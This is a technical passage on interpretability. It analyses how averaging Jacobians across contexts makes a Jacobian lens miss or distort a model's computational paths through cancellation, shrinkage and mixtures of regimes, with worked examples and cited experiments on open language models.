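Cosine similarities between pairs of contexts can distinguish exact opposition from unrelated directions, which the mean alone can't do. The similarities are $+1$ or $-1$ under exact opposition and mostly near zero for unrelated directions. One sign per context is enough to correct an exact opposition, whereas unrelated responses need a separate output direction for each group of contexts.

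A theorem by Ostrow and colleagues gives a condition under which averaging isolates the shared part of the Jacobian. It uses the average absolute overlap between the context-specific responses in two random contexts, divided by the mean squared size of the context-specific part. Let $\eta$ be the largest value of this ratio over all input directions. If the context-specific part is no larger than the shared part, then what remains of it after averaging is at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times the largest shared gain, or 10% of that gain for $\eta = 0.01$. Exactly opposed responses have an absolute overlap as large as their squared size, so $\eta = 1$ and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the responses cancel completely.

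Experiments with steering vectors suggest that reversals are common. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but 29% to 43% of the samples moved the opposite way. At those rates, if all the shifts were equally large, cancellation would reduce the mean shift to between 14% and 42% of the size of each individual shift. On individual datasets, the share of samples that moved the opposite way ranged from 3% to 50%.

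The shifts were finite, so some of the reversals may come from the function's curvature rather than from a different derivative. The experiment also measured the effect as a single number, the change in the model's preference between answers. A response in an unrelated direction will lower that number about half the time, so a negative effect doesn't prove that the full response pointed in exactly the opposite direction.

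### A path that vanishes from the lens

Ostrow and colleagues construct a small example in which exact opposition removes a path from the lens entirely. It has two perpendicular directions of unit length, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and its Jacobian in context $c$ at lag $\tau$ is

$$K(c,\tau) = s\left(e_1 e_1^{\top} + \xi_c\,(-1)^{\tau}\, e_2 e_2^{\top}\right)$$

where $s$ is positive and $\xi_c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A change along $e_1$ has gain $s$ in every context and at every lag. A change along $e_2$ has a gain of the same size, but its sign depends on the context and alternates from one token to the next. The two paths are equally strong in every individual Jacobian. Their mean is

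$$\bar{J} = s\, e_1 e_1^{\top}$$

which contains only the first path. The retained share is one half for the whole matrix and zero for the direction $e_2$.

The lens maps any activation along $e_2$ to the zero vector, so the second path can't contribute to the ranked list of tokens. Researchers can't use the lens to intervene on that path either, because every token's intervention direction, $\bar{J}^{\top}w$, lies along $e_1$.

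A path can vanish in this way however much the activations vary along it. If the activations have variance $\beta$ along $e_1$ and 1 along $e_2$, independently of the signs $\xi_c$, the averaged Jacobian is the same for every $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, about 99% of the variance lies along $e_2$, the direction that the lens omits. The lens can therefore miss the direction in which a model's activations vary most, although this example does not show that it does so in trained models.

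### Cancellation across lags

The factor $(-1)^{\tau}$ in the example causes a separate cancellation within a single context. The lens averages over later token positions, and a change can raise a word's score at one position and lower it at the next. For instance, a signal that a noun is coming might raise the scores of nouns at the next token and lower them at the one after. Ostrow and colleagues contrast this word-by-word information with the topic of a document, which influences many positions in a similar way.

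Cancellation can also happen gradually, without an abrupt change of sign. If the response keeps its size but rotates by 2.8 degrees per token, it completes a full turn over 128 tokens, and its mean over those lags is zero. A response that fades without rotating also has a small mean, but its lag coherence is 1, and the mean is small because the later responses are small, not because they cancel.

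Ostrow and colleagues propose correcting for rotating responses by multiplying the response at lag $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging, which undoes a rotation by the angle $\omega$ per token. In a toy task, the modified lens favoured hidden variables whose rotation matched the chosen $\omega$. Cancellation across contexts has no equally simple correction, because the sign of the response depends on the text instead of changing by a fixed amount per token.

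The effect of lag cancellation also depends on how response strength is distributed over positions. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs, many with a lag at or near zero, accounted for most of the squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. They built lenses from only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a required intermediate concept appeared among the top 10 tokens. The average count rose from 18.7 with all pairs to 22.1 with the strongest 20%, but fell to 16.5 with the strongest 1%. The improvement is consistent with the weaker pairs contributing mostly incoherent responses. However, the filter selects pairs by size alone, so it keeps strong pairs even when they oppose one another.

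### A task with known signs

To test their theory against a known answer, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose tokens give only partial information about hidden states that change step by step. Each of three hidden states was a position on a ring. A token revealed all three with probability 0.2 and was otherwise blank, so a good predictor had to remember the last revealed positions and project them forward. The best possible predictor, the Bayes filter, has an explicit formula, so its coherences can be calculated in advance. The transformers learned to predict about as well as the filter.

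In the lag experiment, each ring had eight positions, and the three states advanced by 0, 2 and 4 positions per step. A state that advances by 4 moves to the opposite side of the ring at every step, so the effect of a revealed position alternates in sign. The filter's lag coherences for the three states were 1, 0.35 and 0.24, although the mean size of the response was the same.

The last figure is above zero because the filter's memory fades. On average, the response at each lag is 0.61 times the size of the one before, so the responses are proportional to $-0.61$, $0.38$, $-0.23$ and so on, which sum to $-0.38$. Their absolute sizes sum to 1.59, and $0.38/1.59 = 0.24$.

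As predicted, the trained transformers' lens directions matched the three states in order of lag coherence. This held in all eight training runs when the lens read the token embeddings, and in seven of the eight when it read the residual stream between the two layers.

A further experiment tested how coherence trades off against strength. It used one stationary and one rotating state and varied the stationary state's persistence, the probability that a state follows its regular motion instead of jumping to a random position. The theory's formula gives a stationary state with persistence 0.65 the same weight in the lens as a state with persistence 0.95 that advances two positions per step. The mean response size is 0.44 for the stationary state and 1.50 for the rotating one, so cancellation removes about 70% of the rotating state's response. In transformers trained on this task, the order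 of the two states' weights in the lens reversed within about 0.07 of the predicted persistence.

To vary context coherence, Ostrow and colleagues gave each state two possible values and added a key, visible one step before the token, that determined whether the token showed the true value or its opposite. The derivative of the filter's belief with respect to the displayed value therefore changes sign with the key. The filter's context coherence equals the mean of the key, which they set to 0, 0.75 and 1 for the three states. A mean of 0.75 means that the token shows the true value in 87.5% of cases and the opposite in 12.5%, a difference of 75 percentage points.

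The lens again ordered the states as predicted in both the filter and the transformers, although the transformers' results were noisier than in the other experiments. Some lens directions tracked the key itself, or whether the token revealed anything. The transformers' coherences covered a narrower range than the filter's. They were much higher than the filter's for the state with key mean 0, whose effects cancel completely in the filter, and lower for the other two states.

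Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting context-independent information. Alternatively, a change inside the transformer may have side effects that the key doesn't control. If such a side effect were half the size of the sign-changing response and perpendicular to it, it would raise the context coherence from 0 to 0.45. The sign-changing response would still cancel completely, leaving only the side effect in the mean. A high coherence in a trained model therefore doesn't show that the path of interest has survived averaging.

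### Coherence in four open models

Ostrow and colleagues also measured coherence in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They computed Jacobians from the middle layer to the last one and fitted a lens on 512 Wikipedia articles. They took the 50 input directions that the lens amplifies most and measured the model's response to each over 128 lags in 80 new contexts from news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. They repeated the analysis three or five times for each model.

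The lens directions were more coherent than random ones in all four models, across both contexts and lags. Coherence fell steadily from the first lens direction to the fiftieth, most steeply in Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models. This is partly by construction, because the lens ranks directions by the product of response size and the two coherences. But the experiment also showed that directions selected on encyclopedia articles remained relatively coherent on quite different kinds of text.

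A direction can have a strong effect on the output without being coherent, as a comparison with principal component analysis shows. This method finds the directions along which activations vary most, and these had surprisingly large effects on the output. In Qwen3-14B, their effects were as strong as those of the lens directions from about the sixth direction onwards, but the lens was better at finding coherent directions.

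Fifty directions are 1% to 2% of the dimensions of these models' residual streams, so the results for the leading directions can't be extended to the whole matrix. The number of sampled contexts also sets a lower limit on the measured coherence. With 80 independent contexts and responses of equal size, a direction whose effects cancel completely would still have a measured coherence of about 0.11. Averaging over repeated runs makes this figure more stable but doesn't lower it.

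These measurements also leave out lag 0, where the residual stream carries part of any change directly to the final layer in the same way in every context. Including lag 0 would probably raise the measured context coherence.

### Directions along which activations vary

At each activation, Mackey and colleagues estimated the directions in which the activations vary by following small changes in the input tokens, towards similar tokens, through the model's earlier layers. They then removed the local Jacobian's response to all other directions. The ratio they report compares the retained share of these restricted Jacobians with that of the full Jacobians.

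The table shows the ratio at several layers. The figures in brackets are a baseline, explained below, calculated from the number of directions kept.

| Layer | Qwen-2.5 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.13) | 0.59 (0.10) |
| 8 | 0.72 (0.16) | 0.59 (0.15) | 0.71 (0.12) |
| 12 | 0.88 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.69 (0.09) |
| 16 | 0.69 (0.13) | 0.28 (0.10) | 0.77 (0.05) |
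| 20 | 0.33 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.08) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| 24 | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.08) | 0.60 (0.04) |
| 28 | – | – | 0.44 (0.03) |

Qwen's ratio peaks at layer 12, while LLaMA's declines from the start. OLMo's stays much higher and clearly declines only in the last quarter of the network.

These ratios don't give the absolute share lost. A ratio of 0.13 means that the restricted Jacobians retain a share of 0.065 if the full Jacobians retain 0.5, but only 0.0065 if the full ones retain 0.05. The restricted part can, however, be compared directly with the full Jacobian. At layer 24 of Qwen, the restricted Jacobians have 46% of the root-mean-square size of the full ones, while their mean has only 16% of the size of the full mean.

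Some or all of the decline may occur because each context keeps a different set of directions, which lowers the ratio even without cancellation. To estimate this effect, suppose each context keeps a fraction $f$ of all directions, chosen at random and independently of its Jacobian. This multiplies the mean Jacobian by $f$, and therefore its squared size by $f^2$, but it multiplies the mean squared size of the individual Jacobians by $f$. The ratio of retained shares is therefore $f^2/f = f$, even when all the full Jacobians are identical. The table uses $f$ as its baseline.

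At layer 24, the ratios for Qwen and LLaMA are not far above the baseline, so most of the low coherence could reflect activations that vary along different directions in different contexts. In OLMo, the ratio at the same layer is about 15 times the baseline, so its contexts must have much more in common. The lens loses the restricted signal whether the cause is different directions or opposition between contexts, but only opposition would mean that the same input change has opposite effects.

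### Sampling noise

A path whose mean gain is zero over the full distribution of contexts will rarely have a mean of exactly zero in a finite sample. With $N$ independent contexts, the sample mean typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the path's root-mean-square gain. This is about 32% with 10 contexts, 10% with 100 and 3% with 1,000, the number of prompts in the original lens recipe. For example, if a path's gain is $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability, its mean gain over 1,000 contexts would typically be about $+0.06$ or $-0.06$.

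The number of independent contexts can be much smaller than the number of derivatives. A 128-token passage supplies 111 source positions in the standard procedure, so 1,000 passages supply 111,000. If the signs were independent at every position, the noise would be about 0.3% of the root-mean-square gain. But a rule at the start of a passage can give every position in that passage the same sign. In that case, the passages are the independent units, and the noise is still 3%.

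Noise of this size can matter because the lens multiplies the averaged Jacobian by the whole activation. Suppose an activation has strength 20 along the cancelled direction and strength 1 along a direction with a constant gain of 0.5. The residual gain of 0.06 then contributes about 1.2 to the output, more than twice the 0.5 from the other direction. The tokens it promotes would depend on which prompts happened to be sampled, and a lens fitted on other prompts would be as likely to suppress those tokens as to promote them.

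Refitting a lens on different data can detect this. *JLD* (2026) uses a Jacobian lens on an image model to measure how similar two pictures look. It compared a lens fitted on 100 images with lenses fitted on each half of the set. The directions they selected overlapped by 0.935 to 0.963, where 1 means identical subspaces. Even with 10 images, the overlap was 0.877. The full fit included the images from both halves, which raises the overlap, and an image model may behave differently from a language model. Still, the leading directions of a lens can evidently be stable with little data.

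Such agreement rules out large sampling noise but not cancellation, since a path whose effects cancel will be missing from every well-estimated lens. Adding more contexts of the same kind only moves the path's estimated mean gain closer to zero. Recovering the path requires averaging over a different set of contexts. In the task with keys, for example, the average could include only contexts in which the token shows the true value, so that the response always has the same sign.

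## Shrinkage of paths that are open only in some contexts

A path can lose most of its strength in the mean without ever reversing its effect. It only has to be closed in most contexts. Suppose a change along the input direction $v$ moves the output by $g\,u$ in a fraction $p$ of contexts, where $u$ has length 1, and does nothing in the rest. The mean response is $\bar{J}v = p\,g\,u$ and the mean squared size of the responses is $p\,g^2$, so the retained share is

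$$R(v) = \frac{(p\,g)^2}{p\,g^2} = p$$

The mean response has the right direction, but where the path is open it is only $p$ times as large as the local response. The mean size of the individual responses is also $p\,g$, so the context coherence is exactly 1. The loss appears entirely in the evenness of gain, the factor of the retained share that depends only on the response sizes. A test that compares directions, such as the cosine similarity between local and mean responses, gives a perfect score in every context where the path is open and is undefined in the others, where the local response is zero.

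### Different paths with the same mean gain

The four paths below all have a mean gain of 0.3. The last column gives the typical sampling error of that mean when estimated from 1,000 independent contexts.

| Gain when open | Contexts in which the path is open | Mean gain | Root-mean-square gain | Retained share | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | all | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
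| 30 | 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

We cannot distinguish these paths using $\bar{J}$ alone, because averaging discards the difference between them. The rarest path is also hard to estimate, because about 37% of samples of 1,000 contexts contain none in which it is open, and a lens fitted on such a sample omits the path.

The fraction $p$ depends on both the texts and the model. A path that handles the wording of contracts might be open throughout a contract and closed throughout an encyclopedia article. Researchers can therefore raise $p$ by choosing a narrower set of contexts. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, averaged Jacobians over entities of a single type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for". The better the resulting lens ranked the model's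 answers for a relation, the more faithfully a linear map fitted to that relation reproduced them (rank correlation 0.74 across 28 relations). They did not run the ordinary Jacobian lens on the same test, so it is unclear how much the narrower average helped.

### Neurons as gates

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, identified where a transformer's gates are. Golden fixed the gate values in the feed-forward layers, the attention weights and the denominators in the normalisation layers at their values for one input, which was enough to turn the whole computation into an almost exactly linear map for that input.

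The simplest feed-forward block multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, adds a constant to get one number $z_k$ for each neuron, applies an activation function $\phi$ to each number and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{out}}$. Its Jacobian is

$$J = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

where $\text{diag}$ puts the slopes on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. Only the slopes depend on the context, so averaging affects nothing else:

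$$\mathbb{E}[J] = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)]\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

The ReLU activation function returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 or 0. *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (2023) notes that the expected slope is the expectation of a step function, which is how often the neuron fires. A neuron that fires in 5% of contexts therefore appears in the mean Jacobian as if its slope were always 0.05.

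A least-squares linear fit has the same problem. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the best linear approximation of such a block for Gaussian inputs, and it contains the same mean slopes. In their classifier of handwritten digits, the share of variance that the linear fit left unexplained began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps, while the error of a quadratic fit stayed nearly constant. A quadratic fit can partly represent a gate that opens and closes because its slope changes with the input, which a single matrix can't do.

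In some language models, neurons rarely fire. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of feed-forward activations that are exactly zero. In Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, 92.7% were zero on average, and at least 91.7% were zero in each of 256 batches of text. In Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50% early in training to 82%.

These percentages are averages over neurons, so they don't determine $p$ for any particular neuron. If 7.3% of the neurons always fired and the rest never did, the overall figure would be the same and there would be no shrinkage. However, Zhu and colleagues note that different tokens activate different neurons, so at least some of the zeros come from gates that open and close.

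Both models use squared ReLU, whose slope is $2z$ when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The gain therefore varies even among contexts where the neuron fires, which lowers the retained share further. If $z$ is normally distributed and positive 7.3% of the time, the retained share is about 0.04, compared with 0.073 for ordinary ReLU.

Shrinkage looks different when many neurons contribute to one response. Suppose an input change reaches a large number of ReLU neurons equally, each neuron opens independently with probability $p$, and their output directions are perpendicular. The retained share is still $p$. Roughly the same number of neurons is open in every context, so the responses have about the same size, but they point in different directions because different neurons are open. The evenness of gain is therefore close to 1, and the context coherence is about $\sqrt{p}$, or 0.27 for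 $p = 0.073$. Measured on the whole block, the responses would seem to disagree between contexts, although each neuron alone has a coherence of 1.

### Gated feed-forward layers

Most current models use a gated design instead. According to *Prox* (2026), the commonest version is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each neuron computes two numbers from the input, $a = W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $b = W_{\text{up}}x$, and outputs $b$ times $\text{SiLU}(a)$. The function SiLU multiplies $a$ by a smooth switch that runs from 0 to 1, so it is close to $a$ for large positive values and close to 0 for large negative ones. By the product rule, the Jacobian has two terms:

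$$J = W_{\text{down}}\Big[\text{diag}\big(\text{SiLU}(a)\big)\,W_{\text{up}} + \text{diag}\big(b \odot \text{SiLU}'(a)\big)\,W_{\text{gate}}\Big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Averaging replaces each diagonal with its mean. In the term with $W_{\text{up}}$, the mean gate value takes the place of the firing frequency, so this path mostly shrinks. The diagonal in the other term contains $b$, which can have either sign, so that path can cancel as well as shrink. Its mean also depends on how $b$ and the slope vary together, so the mean of each alone isn't enough to calculate it.

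*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models with SiLU gates have no strictly zero activations, though many are effectively zero. These small values can matter when the gate is nearly closed most of the time. Suppose $a$ is 3 in a tenth of contexts and $-3$ in the rest. The gate value is then 2.86 when open and $-0.14$ when nearly closed, with a mean of 0.16. If the gate closed fully, the mean would be 0.29. The slightly negative values therefore remove almost half of the mean and reduce the retained share from 0.1 to 0.03.

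### Attention weights

If a change at source position $t$ doesn't alter a head's attention weights, the head passes the change on to target position $t'$ in proportion to the attention weight $\alpha_{t',t}$. The head's Jacobian from $t$ to $t'$ is then $\alpha_{t',t}\,W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that combines the head's value and output matrices.

If a head can attend to 100 positions from a target position and every pair of positions counts equally, the mean attention weight is 0.01 however the head distributes its attention, because the weights sum to 1. The averaged Jacobian is therefore $0.01\,W_{OV}$ in every case. A head that puts all its weight on one position has a gain of 1 for that pair and 0 for the other 99, and its retained share is 0.01. A head that spreads its weight evenly has a gain of 0.01 for every pair, and its retained share is 1.

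Because the original lens procedure sums over target positions, the coefficient of $W_{OV}$ is the total weight that a source position receives from all targets. If the procedure left out no positions, the mean of this total would be exactly 1 for every head. The direct route along the residual stream also has a coefficient of 1 in this sum, so averaging does not weaken attention relative to it, but it does erase the difference between source positions. For example, a name that 20 later tokens attend to with full weight has a coefficient of 20, and a comma that no token attends to has a coefficient of 0, but the lens uses a coefficient of about 1 for both.

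### Normalisation layers

A transformer rescales the residual stream before most attention and feed-forward blocks. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector $x$ by its root-mean-square size $r$ and multiplies each component by a learned constant from a vector $\gamma$. If we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{x\,x^{\top}}{d\,r^2}\right)$$

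where $d$ is the number of components. The bracket removes any change along $x$ itself, because making the whole vector longer does not affect the normalised result. Every other change has a gain proportional to $1/r$. When the activation is twice as large, the same small change has half the effect. The older LayerNorm has the same inverse dependence, and *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) gives its scale as $\gamma/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the components.

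This gate never closes, but its gain is much larger when activations are small. If $r$ is 1 in a tenth of contexts and 10 in the rest, the gains are 1 and 0.1, and the mean over contexts is 0.19. More than half of that mean comes from the contexts with small activations. The mean is about a fifth of the correct gain in those contexts and almost double the correct gain in the others. The retained share is 0.33.

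Extreme cases occur in practice. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes a training method that calculates these Jacobians by formula. The method needed a minimum value for the root-mean-square size, because outlier tokens destabilised the training of OLMo models without it.

### Gates that respond to the change

A gate contributes to a derivative by scaling a change that passes through it and, in some cases, by opening or closing slightly in response to that change. In attention, the second effect occurs when a changed query or key changes the weights. In the earlier formula for two positions, this effect is proportional to $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, which is 0.25 when the weights are equal but about 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The path through the query is therefore open mainly when the head's attention is divided, and averaging over contexts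 shrinks it if the head usually concentrates on one position.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also computed lenses with the attention weights held fixed, which removes this path. This barely changed how well the lens read concepts, but it could increase the effect of removing lens directions from the model's activations.

The 2026 post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* introduces the R-lens, which does something similar for the other two gates. It treats the normalisation denominator and the switch inside SiLU as constants, and it halves both terms of the gated feed-forward Jacobian. It then averages over contexts as usual. In all but the smallest models tested, the R-lens placed required intermediate concepts among the top ten tokens more often than the Jacobian lens did. In the sentence "The athlete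 Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" on the token "Jordan" at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 20.

The R-lens still averages gate values over contexts, so rarely open paths still shrink. Its success suggests that part of the noise in early-layer readouts comes from the derivatives of the gates rather than from this shrinkage. But halving the feed-forward terms also changes their strength relative to the direct route, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

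### When shrinkage changes the ranked list

If averaging multiplied every path by the same factor, the lens's final normalisation would remove that factor and the ranked list would stay the same. Rohweder and colleagues leave the scale factor out of their own lens for this reason.

Scale matters again when a readout includes a constant term, as Hernandez and colleagues found in 2023 with their maps for individual relations. The constant is roughly the mean answer for the example subjects. If the matrix is too small, the constant dominates and the readout returns much the same answer for every subject. In GPT-J, multiplying the matrix by 2.25 raised the readout's average agreement with the model's answers from 43% to 59%. For the sports that athletes play, they found that the output changed 2.5 times as much between pairs of subjects as the mean Jacobian predicted. For the birthplaces associated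 with names, it changed 4.3 times as much as predicted.

Averaging is only one possible cause of these ratios. The Jacobians were computed only at the subjects, and moving from one subject to another is a large step. If the function is flat near each subject and steep in between, every local Jacobian underestimates the total change, even before averaging. Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalisation, which prevents changes in the scale of the input from reaching the output.

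Unequal shrinkage changes the ordinary lens's ranking, as in the earlier example with three paths. In a context where all the paths are open, the lens orders their tokens by $p\,g$ instead of $g$. A path that is open 7.3% of the time needs almost 14 times the gain of an always-open path to rank as high.

Averaging can't shrink all paths equally, because the direct route along the residual stream has no gate and keeps a gain of 1 in every context. Shrinkage therefore makes the Jacobian lens more like the logit lens, which uses only the direct route. But in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions the two lenses assign to the same token are nearly perpendicular, so the gated paths together must outweigh the direct one there, even after averaging. The directions become more similar in later layers and almost identical in the last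 few.

### A few contexts with very high gain

Averaging can also make a rare path too prominent. Suppose one path has a gain of 100 in 1% of contexts and is closed in the rest, while another has a gain of 0.5 in every context. The mean gain is 1 for the first path and 0.5 for the second. If an activation contains equal amounts of the two paths' input directions, the lens ranks the rare path's token first, which is wrong in 99% of contexts.

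Gains this uneven can arise because effects multiply from layer to layer. Ostrow and colleagues write the mean response size as

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T\chi}\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of layers between source and target and $\chi$ is the growth rate per layer, which varies with the context and the lag. The exponential gives fast-growing contexts much more weight than the rest. Over 16 layers, let the growth rate be 0.3 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the others. The gains are then about 122 and 1, and the 1% supply 55% of the mean.

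In a simple model, this effect grows with depth. Suppose the logarithm of the gain has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The evenness of gain is then $e^{-\sigma^2}$. If each layer adds an independent fluctuation to the logarithm with standard deviation 0.25, $\sigma^2$ is 1 after 16 layers and 2 after 32, so the evenness falls from 0.37 to 0.14. The gains would be even more uneven if gates in successive layers tended to open together.

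Gurnee and colleagues considered several ways to limit the influence of extreme contexts, such as excluding positions with unusually large residual-stream vectors and prompts with unusually large Jacobians. Performance was fairly consistent across the versions of the lens they report, so extreme contexts don't seem to determine whether the lens can read a concept in Sonnet 4.5. They could still distort the sizes of the gains, which that test does not measure.

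The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey changes how much each group of contexts counts. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster and adds the eight means using fitted weights, which can be negative. A rare cluster can therefore get more weight than its frequency would give it, and a high-gain cluster can get less. But the sum is still one matrix per layer, so a path that gains weight also gains it in contexts where it is closed.

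### Strong position pairs in Qwen3-8B

The concentration of squared Jacobian size in a small fraction of position pairs, which Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, may be another case of such dominance. They call this squared size the Jacobian energy:

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\|\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right\|^2$$

The concentration increased with the depth of the source layer. The strong pairs were those whose source and target were the same position or close together, and those involving particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

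Yan and colleagues conclude that a minority of pairs dominates the averaged Jacobian. Energy overstates this dominance because it is computed from squared sizes, while the mean is not. If a tenth of the pairs have size 10 and the rest have size 1, the strong pairs account for 92% of the energy but only 53% of the summed size. Part of the concentration also comes from the architecture, because the direct route contributes an identity matrix whenever source and target are the same position, whatever the text. Such pairs make up 2% of all pairs in a passage of 100 tokens.

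The filtered lenses were all built from the same 200 examples. The concept score is described as a recall rate, but it counts the combinations of layer and position at which a required concept reaches the top ten, so longer prompts can score higher. It also doesn't penalize a lens for showing a concept where the model isn't using it. A separate score for next-token prediction counts the consecutive layers at the end of the network in which the lens's top token is the actual next token.

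| Pairs used | Concept count, overall | Concept count, multi-step questions | Concept count, multilingual prompts | Final layers with the right next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 | 38.53 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 | 48.40 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 | 47.38 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 | 31.56 | 0.98 |
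| Same position only | 17.07 | 13.28 | 33.61 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 | 30.44 | 0.63 |

Shrinkage is one possible explanation for the improvement at 20% and 10%. Suppose a path has gain $g$ in a fraction $p$ of pairs and is closed in the rest. If the filter keeps a larger fraction $q$ that includes all the open pairs, the path's mean gain rises from $p\,g$ to $p\,g/q$. For example, a path with gain 3 in a tenth of pairs has a mean gain of 0.3 over all pairs, but 1.5 when the filter keeps the strongest fifth. It then ranks above a path with a constant gain of 0.5. The filtered lens no longer estimates the average effect over all pairs, because it overstates the rare path's mean gain fivefold.

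The earlier explanation, that the weak pairs mainly add incoherent responses, fits the improvement equally well. Neither explanation accounts for why keeping the strongest half made no difference. Yan and colleagues give no error margins for the counts, tested only one model and describe the work as unfinished.

At 1%, the filter seems to keep little besides pairs whose source and target are at the same position. Its scores are close to those for same-position pairs alone, both overall and on the two kinds of prompt shown. Multi-step questions depend more on connections between positions. Their count was highest with the lens that excluded same-position pairs, and every filter that selected pairs by strength lowered the count.

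## Mixtures of regimes reported as one intermediate map

Cancellation and shrinkage each weaken a path in the mean. Averaging can also leave every path visible but produce a map that the model never applies. This happens when contexts fall into regimes with different characteristic maps. English and Chinese texts might form two such regimes, as might prose and computer code.

### Spread within and between regimes

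If regime $k$ contains a fraction $p_k$ of the contexts and $\bar{J}_k$ is the mean Jacobian over those contexts, the overall mean is

$$\bar{J} = \sum_k p_k \bar{J}_k$$

A regime's weight in the averaged Jacobian is its share of the sampled contexts. If 90% of the contexts are English and 10% are Chinese, the average is 0.9 times the English mean plus 0.1 times the Chinese mean.

The spread of the local Jacobians around $\bar{J}$ splits in the same way:

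$$\mathbb{E}\|J_c - \bar{J}\|_F^2 = \sum_k p_k\, \mathbb{E}_{c \in k}\|J_c - \bar{J}_k\|_F^2 + \sum_k p_k \|\bar{J}_k - \bar{J}\|_F^2$$

The first sum is the spread within regimes and the second is the spread between them. The cross terms average to zero, as in the derivation of the retained share. With two regimes, the second sum equals $p_1 p_2 \|\bar{J}_1 - \bar{J}_2\|_F^2$. Fitting one map per regime removes only the spread between regimes, so it hardly helps if most of the spread is within them.

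### Rotations in opposite directions

The earlier example with rotations by 60 degrees to the left and to the right is a mixture of two regimes. If they are equally common, the sideways movements cancel, which leaves

$$\bar{J} = \cos 60^\circ \, I = 0.5\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This map rotates nothing, whereas every context rotates every vector. The squared size of each rotation matrix is 2. The mean accounts for 0.5 of that, so the retained share is 0.25, and the remaining 1.5 is all spread between regimes.

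The mean also shortens vectors when there are no regimes. If the angles are spread evenly between $-60$ and $+60$ degrees, the mean is $0.83\,I$. This gives vectors the wrong length, but leaving their direction unchanged is now typical, since many contexts rotate them by only a few degrees. Ostrow and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model's Jacobians lie on a curved surface in the space of matrices and their mean can easily lie off it.

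If we sort this continuous family into left and right rotations, 72% of its spread lies between the two groups, even though there is no gap between them at zero degrees. A large spread between groups therefore doesn't prove that they are distinct. There must also be a gap between them with few contexts in it.

### One input with two outputs

Suppose that a small change along an activation direction $v$, which represents Japan, pushes the output towards "yen" in financial news and towards "Tokyo" in travel writing. If both kinds of text are equally common and the gain is 1 in each, then

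$$\bar{J}v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{yen}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The lens's final normalisation removes the overall halving, so "yen" and "Tokyo" appear side by side near the top of the list. A reader might conclude that the model pushes towards both words at once, but it does so in neither kind of text. A model that pushed towards both words at half strength in every context would have the same $\bar{J}v$. If the output directions are perpendicular, the retained share is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second, which distinguishes them.

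The input side has the same problem. Suppose the output "yen" depends on direction $v_1$ in one regime and on a perpendicular direction $v_2$ in the other. The lens's intervention direction for "yen" then lies halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$. In either regime, a push along it has 71% of the effect of an equally large push along the direction that "yen" depends on there. The push also moves the activation along the other direction, which may do something else in that regime.

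### Rank, singular values and eigenvalues

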